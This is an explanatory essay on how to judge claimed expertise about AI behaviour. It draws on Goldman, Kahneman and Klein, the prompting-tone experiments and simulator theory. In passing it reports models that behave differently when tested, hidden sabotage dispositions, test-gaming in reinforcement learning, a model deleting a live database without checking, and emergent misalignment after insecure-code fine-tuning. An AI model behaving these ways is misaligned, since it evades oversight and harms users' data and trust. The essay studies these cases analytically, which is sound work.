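# Who Counts as an Expert on How AI Systems Behave, and How Much Weight Their Judgement Deserves

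## What it would mean to be an expert on AI behaviour

Expertise on AI behaviour is the ability to say correctly what an artificial intelligence model does, or would do, in situations where nobody has yet observed it. "AI behaviour" means what a model does across situations, including how this changes after training and what the model tends to do when its input suggests that nobody is observing it. Companies rely on people with this ability, or a reputation for it, when deciding whether to release a model, and governments rely on them when drafting rules. No long-established profession trains or licenses these people, and many of the questions they face have no accepted test for who is right.

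AI companies still have to decide when to release their models. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of a model named Astra because it could not rule out that the model had a critical level of skill at cyberattack. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that its rival Anthropic, traditionally the more cautious of the two, had just concluded that its most capable models needed no pause, provided people followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Two weeks later, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold and that a broad release would follow soon, with the strongest cyber functions open at first only to trusted testers.

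In November, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI raised doubts about the companies' unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a widening gap between what the models can do and what people can control. Some of these insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop, according to the summary in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Anyone deciding whether such a model is fit to use has to rely on incomplete tests and on experienced people who disagree with each other.

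### How engineers make and test a model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its core is a set of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. At the start of training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Engineers then run enormous quantities of text through the program. At each step, it predicts the next word or word fragment, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more probable. After enough steps, the program writes fluent prose and has picked up a good deal of the subject matter of the training text.

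At that stage the model continues text well but makes a poor assistant. Engineers train it further using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for passing tests. Reinforcement learning was one of the two main worries in the November reports because it can also teach a model to game the tests. The other was that models increasingly conceal their reasoning. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, as when a law firm trains a general model on its own contracts.

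None of this produces a written set of rules for the model's behaviour. The code that people wrote is fairly short and specifies only how to combine the weights with the incoming text. Two models can share all of that code and still behave differently, one refusing a request that the other grants, because their weights differ. Nobody chose the weights one by one, and they are stored as numbers without labels. Researchers in interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations in order to explain its behaviour, try to work out what some of these numbers do, but they are far from being able to use such analysis to predict what a model will do next.

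An evaluation is a standard test of a model, scored by a fixed rule. It might consist of a thousand questions with known answers, or a set of harmful requests with a count of refusals. Its weakness is that it samples only the situations its designers thought of. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the more than one hundred experts behind the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that present techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance. The press release for the same report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, adds that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly, so their results may not show how they behave outside the test.

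### Four kinds of question

People who ask for an expert on AI behaviour may want answers to quite different questions. The differences matter because they determine how soon anyone could find out that the expert was wrong.

| Question | Example | When someone can check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How does a model act in ordinary use? | If a user insists on a wrong date, does the model correct it or give way? | Within minutes, for common behaviour |
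| How will a change in training alter it? | If engineers fine-tune a model on insecure code, will it misbehave in matters unrelated to code? | Within hours for a small model, weeks or months for a large one |
| What hidden dispositions does it have? | Would a model that works honestly under test sabotage the work if it judged that nobody was checking? | Not at present, except where a test happens to expose the fault |
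| How will future systems behave? | Will the leading models of 2028 be harder to correct than those of 2026? | Not until the systems exist |

The wrong date is a small case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Anyone can check for it by starting fifty fresh conversations and counting how often it happens. Rare behaviour is harder to detect, even in ordinary use. If a fault appears in one conversation out of 100,000, fifty trials will miss it 99.95% of the time.

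The insecure-code example is a case of what researchers call emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad behaviour leads to broad bad behaviour. Predictions about it can be checked cleanly by testing the same model before and after fine-tuning, though the training run is expensive.

Present methods could reveal that a model has a hidden disposition to cause harm, but they cannot prove that it is safe. One clear case of sabotage shows that a model is capable of it, while a thousand clean tests do not show the reverse, because the model may act differently when it is not being tested. Researchers can get round this problem by planting a disposition themselves and asking others to find it, though a planted disposition may be easier to find than a natural one.

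Forecasts about future systems can eventually be checked if the forecaster stated them precisely enough, but by then the decision that depended on them has usually been made.

### The novice and the two experts

Suppose two people with long experience of a model disagree about whether it is safe, and the person who must decide cannot follow the technical argument. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave this predicament its standard form. Goldman's novice has no opinions in the field, or none firm enough to use. A fellow scientist can judge a colleague by comparing the colleague's claims with their own; the novice cannot, and so has to assess the people in place of the issue. Even *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later paper whose title announces its quarrel with Goldman's approach, grants that there are very good reasons for starting this way, given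 the edge that training confers on experts. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

1. the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the rival's;
2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals of the two by third parties, formal credentials included;
4. signs of interest or bias;
5. the experts' track records.

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, because many of their premises are "esoteric", Goldman's word for statements whose truth the novice cannot assess. But the novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman accepts this as an indirect and inconclusive sign that the first expert knows more. Quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, because coached witnesses give them too.

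The number of people who share an opinion can be a misleading guide to whether it is true. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds no evidence to the guru's word, however many of them there are. The same is true of someone who adopts another person's opinion only 80% of the time, if they are equally likely to adopt it whether it is true or false. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the first person is right than when the first person is wrong, perhaps because they ran their own experiment or checked the first person's reasons for mistakes. An open letter about AI risk with a thousand signatures may therefore reflect a thousand separate judgements or about five, and a reader can't tell which from the number of signatures. Credentials have part of the same problem because, on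 Goldman's analysis, they also rest on agreement. Established people in a field certify newcomers who have mastered the methods and facts that the established people consider fundamental.

An expert's interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A bias is harder for a novice to detect when everyone they might consult in the field shares it.

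Goldman thinks the track record may be the best evidence of the five. A novice can check an expert's record because a statement can be esoteric at one time and easy for anyone to verify later. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Somebody who is repeatedly right in advance about such things must have some special knowledge, and the novice can conclude this without acquiring that knowledge. Luck is a less likely explanation if the question had many possible answers. Once a few people have proved themselves, the novice also has some reason to trust those whom they trained or vouch for.

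A track record in this sense has to include all of a person's checkable predictions, even the wrong ones, and not just a few famous successes. For AI behaviour, these records will be very uneven. Predictions about ordinary use can be checked several times in a morning. Predictions about hidden dispositions may never be checked, so for those the novice has to rely on the four weaker kinds of evidence.

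### When a hunch deserves trust

Much of what experienced people report about models is intuitive judgement, meaning an assessment whose grounds the judge cannot fully state or has not tested, such as "Something is off with this one." Psychologists long disagreed about the value of such judgements in other professions. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options, while Daniel Kahneman had spent a career documenting intuitive error. The two spent several years trying to find out where they differed, and in 2009 they reported that, to their surprise, they mostly agreed.

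Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, adopt Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation brings back information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. For example, nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect dangerous infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not describe how. Interviewers who asked them about particular cases drew out a set of cues. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

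If intuition is recognition, it deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular, with stable relationships between cues that are identifiable in principle and the events that follow. The judge must also have had an adequate chance to learn those relationships through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. A regular environment can still involve chance, as in poker, where better play reliably improves the odds. Long-term political forecasting lacks this regularity, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated specialists were no more accurate at it than untrained newspaper readers.

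Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease he was predicting. Similarly, a person who suspects a model of hostility could question it in ways that draw hostile answers, then take those answers as confirmation.

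A judge's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were close to worthless, but the feeling persisted. Skill also tends to be uneven within a single profession, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable but much less good at spotting fraud, and neither they nor their clients can easily see where the skill ends. People disagree about whether a language model, which its makers may replace within months, behaves regularly enough to train anyone's intuition.

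### Contributing and conversing

Some people who talk well about AI behaviour have never trained a model or run an evaluation. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans introduced a distinction that applies to them. Contributory expertise is the ability to add to a field by doing its work. Interactional expertise is the ability to converse in the field at a practitioner's level without being able to do the work.

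Collins himself was the model for the second. From the mid-1990s he lived among physicists searching for gravitational waves, and by the end of the decade he was joining in their technical talk. In 2000 he argued heatedly with the director of the LIGO detector project over whether a 40-metre prototype had taught the team enough about noise to build instruments four kilometres long. Yet he could not perform the experiments or work through the mathematics, according to a review in American Scientist.

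Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that immersion in a community's talk can give a person an understanding as good as the practitioners' own for making technical judgements. They also offer what they call a bold conjecture, that in principle no test by language alone could tell such a person from a practitioner. They did not really believe this when they began testing it on blind people, who had learned about sight only from conversation, and they were surprised that they could not find the point at which it failed.

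Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that fluent outsiders can match practitioners. Where practitioners are unsure or mistaken, as they often are about hidden dispositions, the outsiders will be too. Collins and Evans also suggest that a person's command of a field's language declines without contact with its practitioners. AI changes so fast that an adviser who left a laboratory two years ago may already have fallen behind.

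Contributory expertise does not require formal qualifications. After fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the hills of Cumbria, local sheep farmers without such qualifications knew things about grazing and rainwater that government scientists needed but were reluctant to learn from them. Heavy users of language models may be in a similar position. They have never adjusted a model's weights, but they may have observed its behaviour in more situations than the engineers who built it.

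### Knowing more, being right and deserving deference

Praise for an expert tends to run together three things that can come apart.

Knowing more than other people is the easiest condition to meet and to demonstrate, but it is not enough by itself. *What Do Experts Know* observes that a student who has taken one chemistry course knows more chemistry than most people and is still not a chemistry expert. Goldman also requires a substantial body of true beliefs and the skill to answer new questions from it. He concedes that someone who knows the evidence and everyone's opinion of it, but is largely wrong on the main question, is an expert in a weak sense. A person could have read every paper on deception in language models and still be wrong about whether a particular model deceives.

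Whether someone is reliably right depends on their results, so Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, include "superior, reproducible performance" in their definition of expertise. They give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, even eloquently, about the stars and human conduct, but whose predictions bear no relation to what happens. They also report that people's claims to expertise are only modestly related to their later performance. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, goes further, arguing that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices. This is too sweeping as a general rule. A review that Kahneman and Klein cite found real skill among astronomers, test pilots and livestock judges, but poor performance among stockbrokers and clinical psychologists. Whether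 a judge of AI models shows real skill probably depends on the question.

Deference requires something more, because it concerns the relation between the expert and the listener. Under some definitions discussed in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, an expert is someone who can help laypeople in their thinking, so a brilliant researcher who could not do that would not count. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, raises the harder case in which experts may be biased or have interests that diverge from the listener's. For example, an engineer who is usually right about a model may own shares in the company that sells it. Being right about the facts also doesn't settle what to do. Specialists should judge how likely a model is to help with a cyberattack, but they should not decide alone how much of that risk the public should bear.

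People hold four competing views about who has earned this trust. Some favour those with long practice, arguing that thousands of hours with the models teach patterns no test has yet captured. Others trust only those who can explain why a model behaves as it does, since they think only an explanation can be safely applied to cases nobody has seen. A third group favours experimenters and scored forecasters, who check their beliefs against results and keep count of their misses. A fourth relies on credentials and official appointment, arguing that a public unable to judge the experts needs institutions to vet them and hold them to account.

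## The case for people with long practice using the models

Some of the people with the most practice at interpreting how large language models (LLMs) behave have never worked on building one. The best known is Janus, a pseudonymous writer whose 2022 essay described language models as simulators of characters. Janus and a loose circle of other users have held long and often strange conversations with models for years, and admirers call them "LLM whisperers". Laboratories employ people with a similar skill. Amanda Askell, a philosopher by training, leads the team at Anthropic that shapes the character of its model Claude. According to TIME, her nickname there is the "Claude whisperer".

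### What practice might teach that tests miss

If intuition is recognition, then long exposure should give people more patterns to recognise. Kahneman and Klein use the standard example of chess, citing an estimate that masters recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight, which lets them see a good move without calculating every line. Someone who has read tens of thousands of a model's replies might similarly learn to notice the slight changes in phrasing that come before a refusal or an invented fact, perhaps long before they can describe those changes.

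Askell argues more specifically for conversation over formal tests. In a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), she said that most of her talk with Claude is meant to map its behaviour. She adjusts each message in response to the previous reply. She thinks that each exchange helps predict a good deal about others, and that a hundred well-chosen questions can be more useful than thousands that differ only slightly.

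Sampling theory supports her second point. If an evaluation has *n* questions and the answers to any two of them have a correlation of *r*, the evaluation estimates the model's average behaviour only as precisely as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent questions would. A thousand close variants with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about two independent questions, while a hundred varied ones with a correlation of 0.01 are equivalent to about fifty. But this assumes that nobody picked the questions for their results. Someone who looks for odd behaviour will see it more often than it normally occurs, so their conversations are better evidence of what a model can do than of how often it does it.

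Askell gives poetry as an example. Claude answers a plain request for a poem about the sun with something short, rhyming and harmless. She gets poems she considers far better when she uses a long prompt (the text a user gives the model) that tells Claude this is its chance to be fully creative. An evaluation that used only the plain request would record only Claude's default poems.

A practised reader may also notice that a test no longer measures what its designers wanted. *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, describes a test in which Claude managed the inbox of someone whose emails all spelled out terrible wrongdoing. Claude gathered the evidence and sent it to a made-up address, essentially "investigative reporter" at a mail provider. A fixed scoring rule would count that as a leak. Bowman pointed out that the model knows perfectly well this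 is no way to reach a journalist, and he took this as a sign that it was playing along with a story. On that reading, the leak is weaker evidence about what Claude would do with a real inbox.

The whisperers say they see behavior that no test with one user and one question could reveal. In the Act I project, people and several different models shared a group chat around the clock, talking about their lives and fixing code together. According to Janus, this showed which models notice nonsense, which become unstable, and which keep acting like an assistant when nobody in the chat wants one.

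Anthropic's researchers have unintentionally checked two observations of this kind. Transcripts had circulated online in which Claude drifted into gratitude and mystical language. Kyle Fish, a specialist at the company, assumed that someone had done a fair amount of steering to get them. He then set up many open-ended conversations between copies of Claude, with as little steering as possible, and nearly all of them moved from consciousness to gratitude, then to what the researchers call a "spiritual bliss" state, and finally to near silence. The people posting transcripts had come across a default behaviour that Fish had discounted.

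In the other check, Bowman tried to reproduce the style most common in that corner of the internet, apocalyptic prophecy presented as computer terminal output, using prompts modelled on those people had posted. Almost none of it appeared. Bowman did not copy the original prompts exactly, so the behaviour may well be real and depend on fine details of wording. Still, Bowman and Fish learned by running the conversations themselves which behaviour came up by itself and which needed careful coaxing. A reader could not have told this from the two sets of transcripts.

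### Which questions give a practised judge feedback

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, a regular environment and enough practice with good feedback, give different answers for the four kinds of question.

Ordinary use comes closest to meeting both conditions. A model's weights stay the same between updates, so similar requests tend to get similar replies, and a heavy user may see hundreds of replies in a day. Chess mastery takes an estimated 10,000 hours, but Kahneman and Klein add that people acquire most skills with much less practice. I therefore expect heavy users to be good at predicting how a familiar model will respond to a familiar sort of request.

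That feedback is incomplete because users see only the replies to the messages they sent. Someone who writes "please" and gets a correct answer has not learned whether the answer would have been correct without it. Practice of this sort teaches people much more about what a model does than about why it does it.

Companies also replace their models within months, but the review of professions that Kahneman and Klein draw on listed static subject matter as one of the things that favour expertise. Some of what a user learned on one model will carry over to its successor and some will become a bad habit, and the user has to practise on the new model to find out which.

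Laboratory staff have a large advantage over outsiders in judging the effects of training. They can watch a model as it trains, and Bowman describes seeing one go from playing whatever character anyone throws at it to something more coherent. They also help make the changes. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss the 20,000-word constitution that sets out Claude's values and is used directly in its training. Outsiders see only finished models. When an interviewer asked why the bliss state had become more of a default in Claude 4, Bowman replied that successive models differ in their training text, their fine-tuning and the weight given to each part of it, and are nowhere near controlled experiments. A person could therefore follow every release closely and still form a confident but mistaken theory of what caused each change.

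Someone who judges a model by talking to it gets almost no feedback about its hidden dispositions, because pleasant conversations can't rule them out any more than clean tests can. Long practice may even make this problem worse, because people's confidence often depends more on how consistent their information is than on how good it is. Evidence that is "both redundant and flimsy", in Kahneman and Klein's phrase, tends to make people overconfident, and a thousand friendly conversations with the same model can easily be evidence of that kind.

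The AI safety researcher known as Davidad wrote that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models had grasped what it means to be good, where earlier ones had only mirrored human values. Davidad's many hours of conversation are decent evidence that the models discuss ethics well and treat Davidad well, but much weaker evidence of how they would act with a great deal of power, because nothing in those hours could have exposed a mistake about that. Some critics go further and worry that long contact with the models distorts a person's judgement of them.

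A model trained by a new method could be unfamiliar even to people who know today's models intimately. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar problem for firefighters in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has been unexpectedly damaged. Years of fighting other fires had given them no chance to learn how such a building behaves. The Act I project's own list of ways it could fail included the possibility that behaviours seen in GPT-4-level models might not appear in the next generation. Several of the whisperers' critics accept much of what they report about present models and disagree only about whether it applies to future ones.

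### The demand for visible results

Skill at using AI models ought to show in what people make with them. In 2026, a commenter on an online forum where many AI safety researchers write asked where to find the whisperers who got better code or pictures out of the models than anyone else. The commenter had looked for great art, software, products or ideas from the whisperers and found none, only models going a bit crazy and saying weird things. The commenter admitted, however, to having only skimmed the whisperers' chat channels.

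One defender of the whisperers suggested that they were very good at jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its makers trained it to refuse. Another participant asked for links and doubted the claim, arguing that a good jailbreak has to leave the model's competence intact and that the whisperers did not seem to measure it. The defender had no links and conceded that without any, there was less reason to rate the whisperers so highly.

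A better reply credited Janus's circle with working out why models fail for particular users. According to this reply, some people are openly hostile to a model, as a programmer might curse at broken code, and get worse work because of it, especially from Claude Opus 4.7. Askell had given similar but milder advice in 2024. When Claude refused a request it should have accepted, she often found the cause in the user's exact wording. She recommends that users reread their messages as if for the first time. Anyone can test this advice immediately by rewording the request.

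Other diagnoses from the same circle are much harder to believe. After Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a user's live database, Janus suggested that it had done so intentionally, or at least subconsciously, because it was angry and hurt. The model wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only a test copy and had not checked. That account is not strong evidence either, because a model's explanation of its own mistake may not be accurate, as Askell said on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Researchers could test whether hostility makes deletion more common by running the same task many times from the same starting point, with courteous messages in half the runs and abusive ones in the rest, but the results would not show whether anything like anger was involved.

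The same defender said that talking to models had given Janus insight into their awareness of being tested. Bowman's reading of the inbox test makes it plausible that experienced people can have such insight. But Bowman does not treat the most obvious clue, a model's remark that a scenario is too weird to be real, as a strong indicator of what researchers care about, and looks instead for behaviour that seems cartoonish. Nobody in the exchange listed cases in which Janus had predicted which tests a model would see through.

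The most persuasive reply explained why there might be little to show. Early language models only continued text, so a user who wanted expert code had to write an opening that looked like the start of an expert's work. An excellent prompt therefore got far better results than a poor one. Fine-tuning has since made models respond like a helpful expert by default, which has removed most of that difference. Askell made a similar point in 2024, saying that simply asking is fine for many tasks and that careful prompting matters when someone wants the "top 2%" of performance, as a company might if its product runs on a single prompt.

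The lack of celebrated art or software is evidence against the claim that whisperers can get results from current models that others can't. It is weaker evidence against their claim to diagnose failures, because someone can be good at diagnosis without being much of a programmer. A fairer test of that skill would give whisperers and ordinary engineers the same batch of users' failed conversations, ask each to propose fixes, and compare how often the fixes work.

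### Controlled tests of prompting advice

Tests of some of the common advice about prompt wording help to explain how experienced people come to believe things that are not generally true. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on a set of very hard questions, asking each question 100 times under each condition. One condition began the prompt with "Please" and another with "I order you". With GPT-4o, this choice changed accuracy on individual questions by as much as 60 percentage points, sometimes in favour of politeness and sometimes against it, but the differences cancelled out across the whole set.

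A user who had tried both wordings on one of those questions would have seen a large, repeatable effect, but would have been wrong to generalize from it.

Rude prompts, which briefly had a reputation for improving a model's answers, made almost no difference in a larger test. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, put 50 questions to ChatGPT-4o in five tones and found 84.8% accuracy with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones, a difference of two questions. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in a second *Mind Your Tone* paper, tested the same model on 570 questions, with ten runs for each tone, and found 81.2% accuracy with very rude prompts and 81.0% with very polite ones.

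*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared three tones on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, using 1,446 questions from six subjects and ten runs of each. Rude prompts tended to do slightly worse. However, only four of the 54 comparisons within single subjects were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about three at the threshold used. The largest of the four was a difference of 3.2 points.

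Threats seemed to have a larger effect at first. In the 570-question experiment, threatening prefixes, such as a warning that the model would face its death, lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 11 percentage points. Two months later, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) repeated the experiment on the same four models, using new prefixes of similar length and telling the models to reason step by step before answering. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a threat replaced a neutral request.

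| Model | May 2026 | July 2026, with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | −11.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.3 | −1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −6.7 | −1.2 |

The effect changed direction for three of the four models. Both the prefixes and the instructions had changed, so the two experiments can't show which was responsible. Either way, a rule about threats learned in May would have been useless or counterproductive in July.

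In the July experiment, the length of the answers also varied with the tone of the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote almost 80% more after a polite request than after a neutral one, which raises the cost for anyone charged by length. Tone may not be the cause, because some of the prompts also included instructions to be brief. The neutral prefix asked for "the single letter" of the right option, and the rude one told the model not to give any extra text.

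None of these experiments tested the familiar advice to offer a model money. They also used multiple-choice questions and mostly small, cheap models, so they don't refute the claim that Claude Opus 4.7, a far more capable model, does worse work on long tasks for hostile users. But they are a reason to ask anyone who offers a general rule about wording which model they learned it on, how many times they tested it, and whether they tried the same request without it.

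## The case for people who can explain why models behave as they do

A heavy user can report what a model has done, but someone who knows why the model did it should also be able to predict what it will do in untried cases. The experiments on threats give a small example. People who had seen only the May results, in which threats made GPT-5-nano much less accurate, could not have known that the effect would almost vanish in July. Anyone who understood how the threats had lowered accuracy could have worked out whether July's new wording and instructions would prevent the drop.

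This is the main argument for trusting people who can explain behaviour, and it matters most for hidden dispositions and future systems, where practical experience teaches us least. Two groups offer such explanations. Theorists reason from how engineers train a model to how it will behave, usually without looking at its weights. Interpretability researchers study the model's internal computations.

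The trouble is that people can find an explanation for almost anything once it has happened. Larrick and Feiler's eloquent astrologer had explanations too.

### Comparing people with and without the explanation

A fair test of an explanation would give two people the same record of a model's behaviour, give only one of them the explanation, and ask both to predict new cases or to change what the model does. The comparison is essential because anybody can make many predictions without an explanation, such as what a chatbot will answer when asked for one plus one.

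Owain Evans, who leads the research group Truthful AI, has made a similar comparison using models themselves. In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, he described fine-tuning two different models on the same facts about the first one, such as whether it would continue a random string of digits with an odd or an even number. The researchers then asked both models new kinds of question about the first. They also swapped the roles, in case one model was simply better at predicting language models in general. Because both models had learned from the same record of behaviour, any advantage the first had in predicting itself had to come from somewhere else. The researchers concluded in their paper that language models can learn about themselves by introspection.

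The evidence on human explainers is less tidy, but the same question applies to it: how well would somebody have done without the explanation?

### Simulator theory

The best-known theory of how language models behave comes from a 2022 essay by Janus. Earlier writers on AI safety had mostly imagined agents that pursue goals, genies that follow orders and oracles that answer questions. According to *Janus Simulators*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Janus argued that models like GPT are none of these.

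The argument starts from training, which corrects a model only for failing to match the text that came next, whether or not that text is true. If a training document is written with confidence but is full of false claims, the best prediction of how it continues is more false claims, made with the same confidence.

To predict text well, a language model has to capture regularities in whatever produced the text. The next line of an argument between two people depends on what each of them wants and knows, so a good predictor needs some representation of both. Janus compares this to inferring the laws of physics from many observed trajectories. Someone who knows the laws can work out what happens from starting points nobody has observed, and a model can likewise continue a conversation that never took place.

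When a program repeatedly adds a model's predicted fragment to the text and runs the model again, the result is a simulation that unfolds over time. Janus calls the model the simulator and the characters it produces "simulacra". People who get one poor answer from a model often conclude that the model can't do better, which is like concluding from a student's failed exam that the laws of physics are bad at chemistry. The distinction is meant to prevent this mistake, since a different opening might have produced a more competent character.

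The context therefore determines which character the model produces. The same weights can produce a virtuous character or a dishonest one, and training to predict text does not favour the success of either. Janus was writing about models that had learned only to continue text. Later writers extended the idea to chatbots, arguing that assistant training makes helpful, honest characters far more likely by default but leaves the others available, so that an unusual prompt or further training can bring them back.

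In symbols, if *c* is a character, the probability of a behaviour in a given context is the sum, over all characters, of P(*c* | context) × P(behaviour | *c*, context). Assistant training mostly changes the first factor. The theory's defenders admit that it is close to a truism, because almost any behaviour fits some imaginable character. The theory is useful only when it predicts which characters a given change will make more likely.

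### Did the theory foresee emergent misalignment?

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Evans and their colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code had made it malicious in conversations unrelated to code. When a user said they were bored, it once suggested going through the medicine cabinet for expired pills that might make them woozy. The finding surprised the team and most of the researchers they had informally polled.

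A two-part essay posted on an AI safety forum in 2026 argues that emergent misalignment should have surprised nobody, because simulator theory had made it obvious more than a year in advance.

Some invented numbers illustrate the reasoning. Suppose that one assistant-like character in 10,000 is a saboteur, that saboteurs always insert a security hole, and that honest programmers do so by accident in one task out of 1,000. Before fine-tuning, the odds are about 10,000 to 1 against a saboteur. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds of a saboteur by 1,000, so after one example they are 10 to 1 against, and after two they are 100 to 1 in favour. Many researchers suspect that training approximates something like this calculation, though it doesn't literally perform it. If the saboteur is also nasty in other ways, it will be nasty in conversations about boredom too.

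Several of the original team's follow-up experiments fit this account well. When the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as teaching a class on security, the effect largely disappeared, as we would expect if the code no longer suggested that its writer was a saboteur. The effect also appeared in a model without assistant training, so it can't be merely the result of fine-tuning damaging that training.

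But the calculation doesn't distinguish between kinds of saboteur. A spy protecting their cover and an internet troll would both insert the security hole every time, so the examples don't change their relative odds. They would differ outside code, where the spy would behave impeccably and the troll would be vile. The essay's author lists both as possible explanations and, even knowing the result, gives the troll a probability of no more than about 20%. If the fine-tuned model had stayed polite on every other subject, the spy would have explained that result just as well.

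Unlike an explanation fitted afterwards, an advance prediction can't be adjusted to suit the result. A claim counts as a prediction only if it was on record before the result and was specific enough that some results would have proved it wrong. The essay offers an earlier post, *Goodbye, Shoggoth*, as such a prediction, published in January 2024, thirteen months before the discovery. The post's passage on reinforcement learning points out that a model has already learned flattery, deceit and every other manipulative trick from its training text, and that reinforcement learning will produce more of any trick that wins a good score from a human rater.

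This is a sensible account of sycophancy. It describes how a rewarded trick becomes more common, but not how training on one bad behaviour would lead to others that nobody had rewarded. A different passage in *Goodbye, Shoggoth* comes closer. It considers what would happen if someone fine-tuned a model on the whole of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for trolling, and then gave it the opening of an academic paper. The trolling might carry over into the paper, perhaps as diagrams with shock images in them, or the model might continue in an academic style. The post predicts some combination of these outcomes and a third, but gives no odds on any of them. 4chan is also a much broader sample of bad behaviour than insecure code. So the post described the mechanism in advance but did not predict the finding.

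The essay's author concedes that nobody guided by simulator theory found emergent misalignment first, though the experiments could easily have been done a year earlier. The author says members of the team that found it had read Janus but were not applying the theory, and considers the finding unusually strong support because the team wasn't looking for such evidence. This answers the worry that believers had picked convenient experiments, but it also means that people who held the theory did no better on the most famous case than people who ignored it.

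One commenter with a rival view said that emergent misalignment was exactly the kind of thing they would have expected five years earlier, because training generalizes in crazy ways that nobody can predict or control. That view is less likely to be proved wrong than simulator theory because it fits almost any odd result. But the misbehaviour resembled a recognizable human type, close to a cartoon villain. Simulator theory implies a human type, and misbehaviour that made no sense in human terms would have counted strongly against it.

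The theory should do best when the training examples have only one natural explanation. In December 2025, members of the same team reported fine-tuning a model to name birds using only outdated names from a book published in 1838. When asked afterwards about a major recent invention, the model named the electrical telegraph. There are many kinds of saboteur, but a nineteenth-century setting is by far the simplest explanation for a list of nineteenth-century bird names, so a theorist could have predicted with some confidence that the model would answer as if it were in that period.

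One experimenter tested simulator theory directly by checking whether a model that has already given wrong answers in a conversation is more likely to give another. The first data showed no such effect, which the experimenter thought was strong evidence against the theory. *I was wrong simulator theory is real* reports that fixing a small bug reversed the result. The experimenter soon admitted that the post's title was an overclaim, because the corrected data also fit several other explanations. Even so, the experiment was a better test than rereading old posts, because the theory could have failed it and at first appeared to. Whether Janus is a good judge of particular models is a separate dispute.

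### Finding the villain inside the model

Interpretability researchers have found something in the models' computations that looks very much like the theorists' troll. As a model processes text, it computes lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller program that learns to rewrite these lists as combinations of a few "features" from a very large stock. Researchers guess what a feature represents by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. They can also "steer" the model by adding the feature to its activations or subtracting it, then observe how the replies change.

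Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) applied this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and each copy began giving malicious answers well beyond the subject it was trained on. They then compared the activations of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning. They used steering to pick, from the thousand most promising features, the ten that best controlled the bad behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", activates on toxic speech by morally dubious characters.

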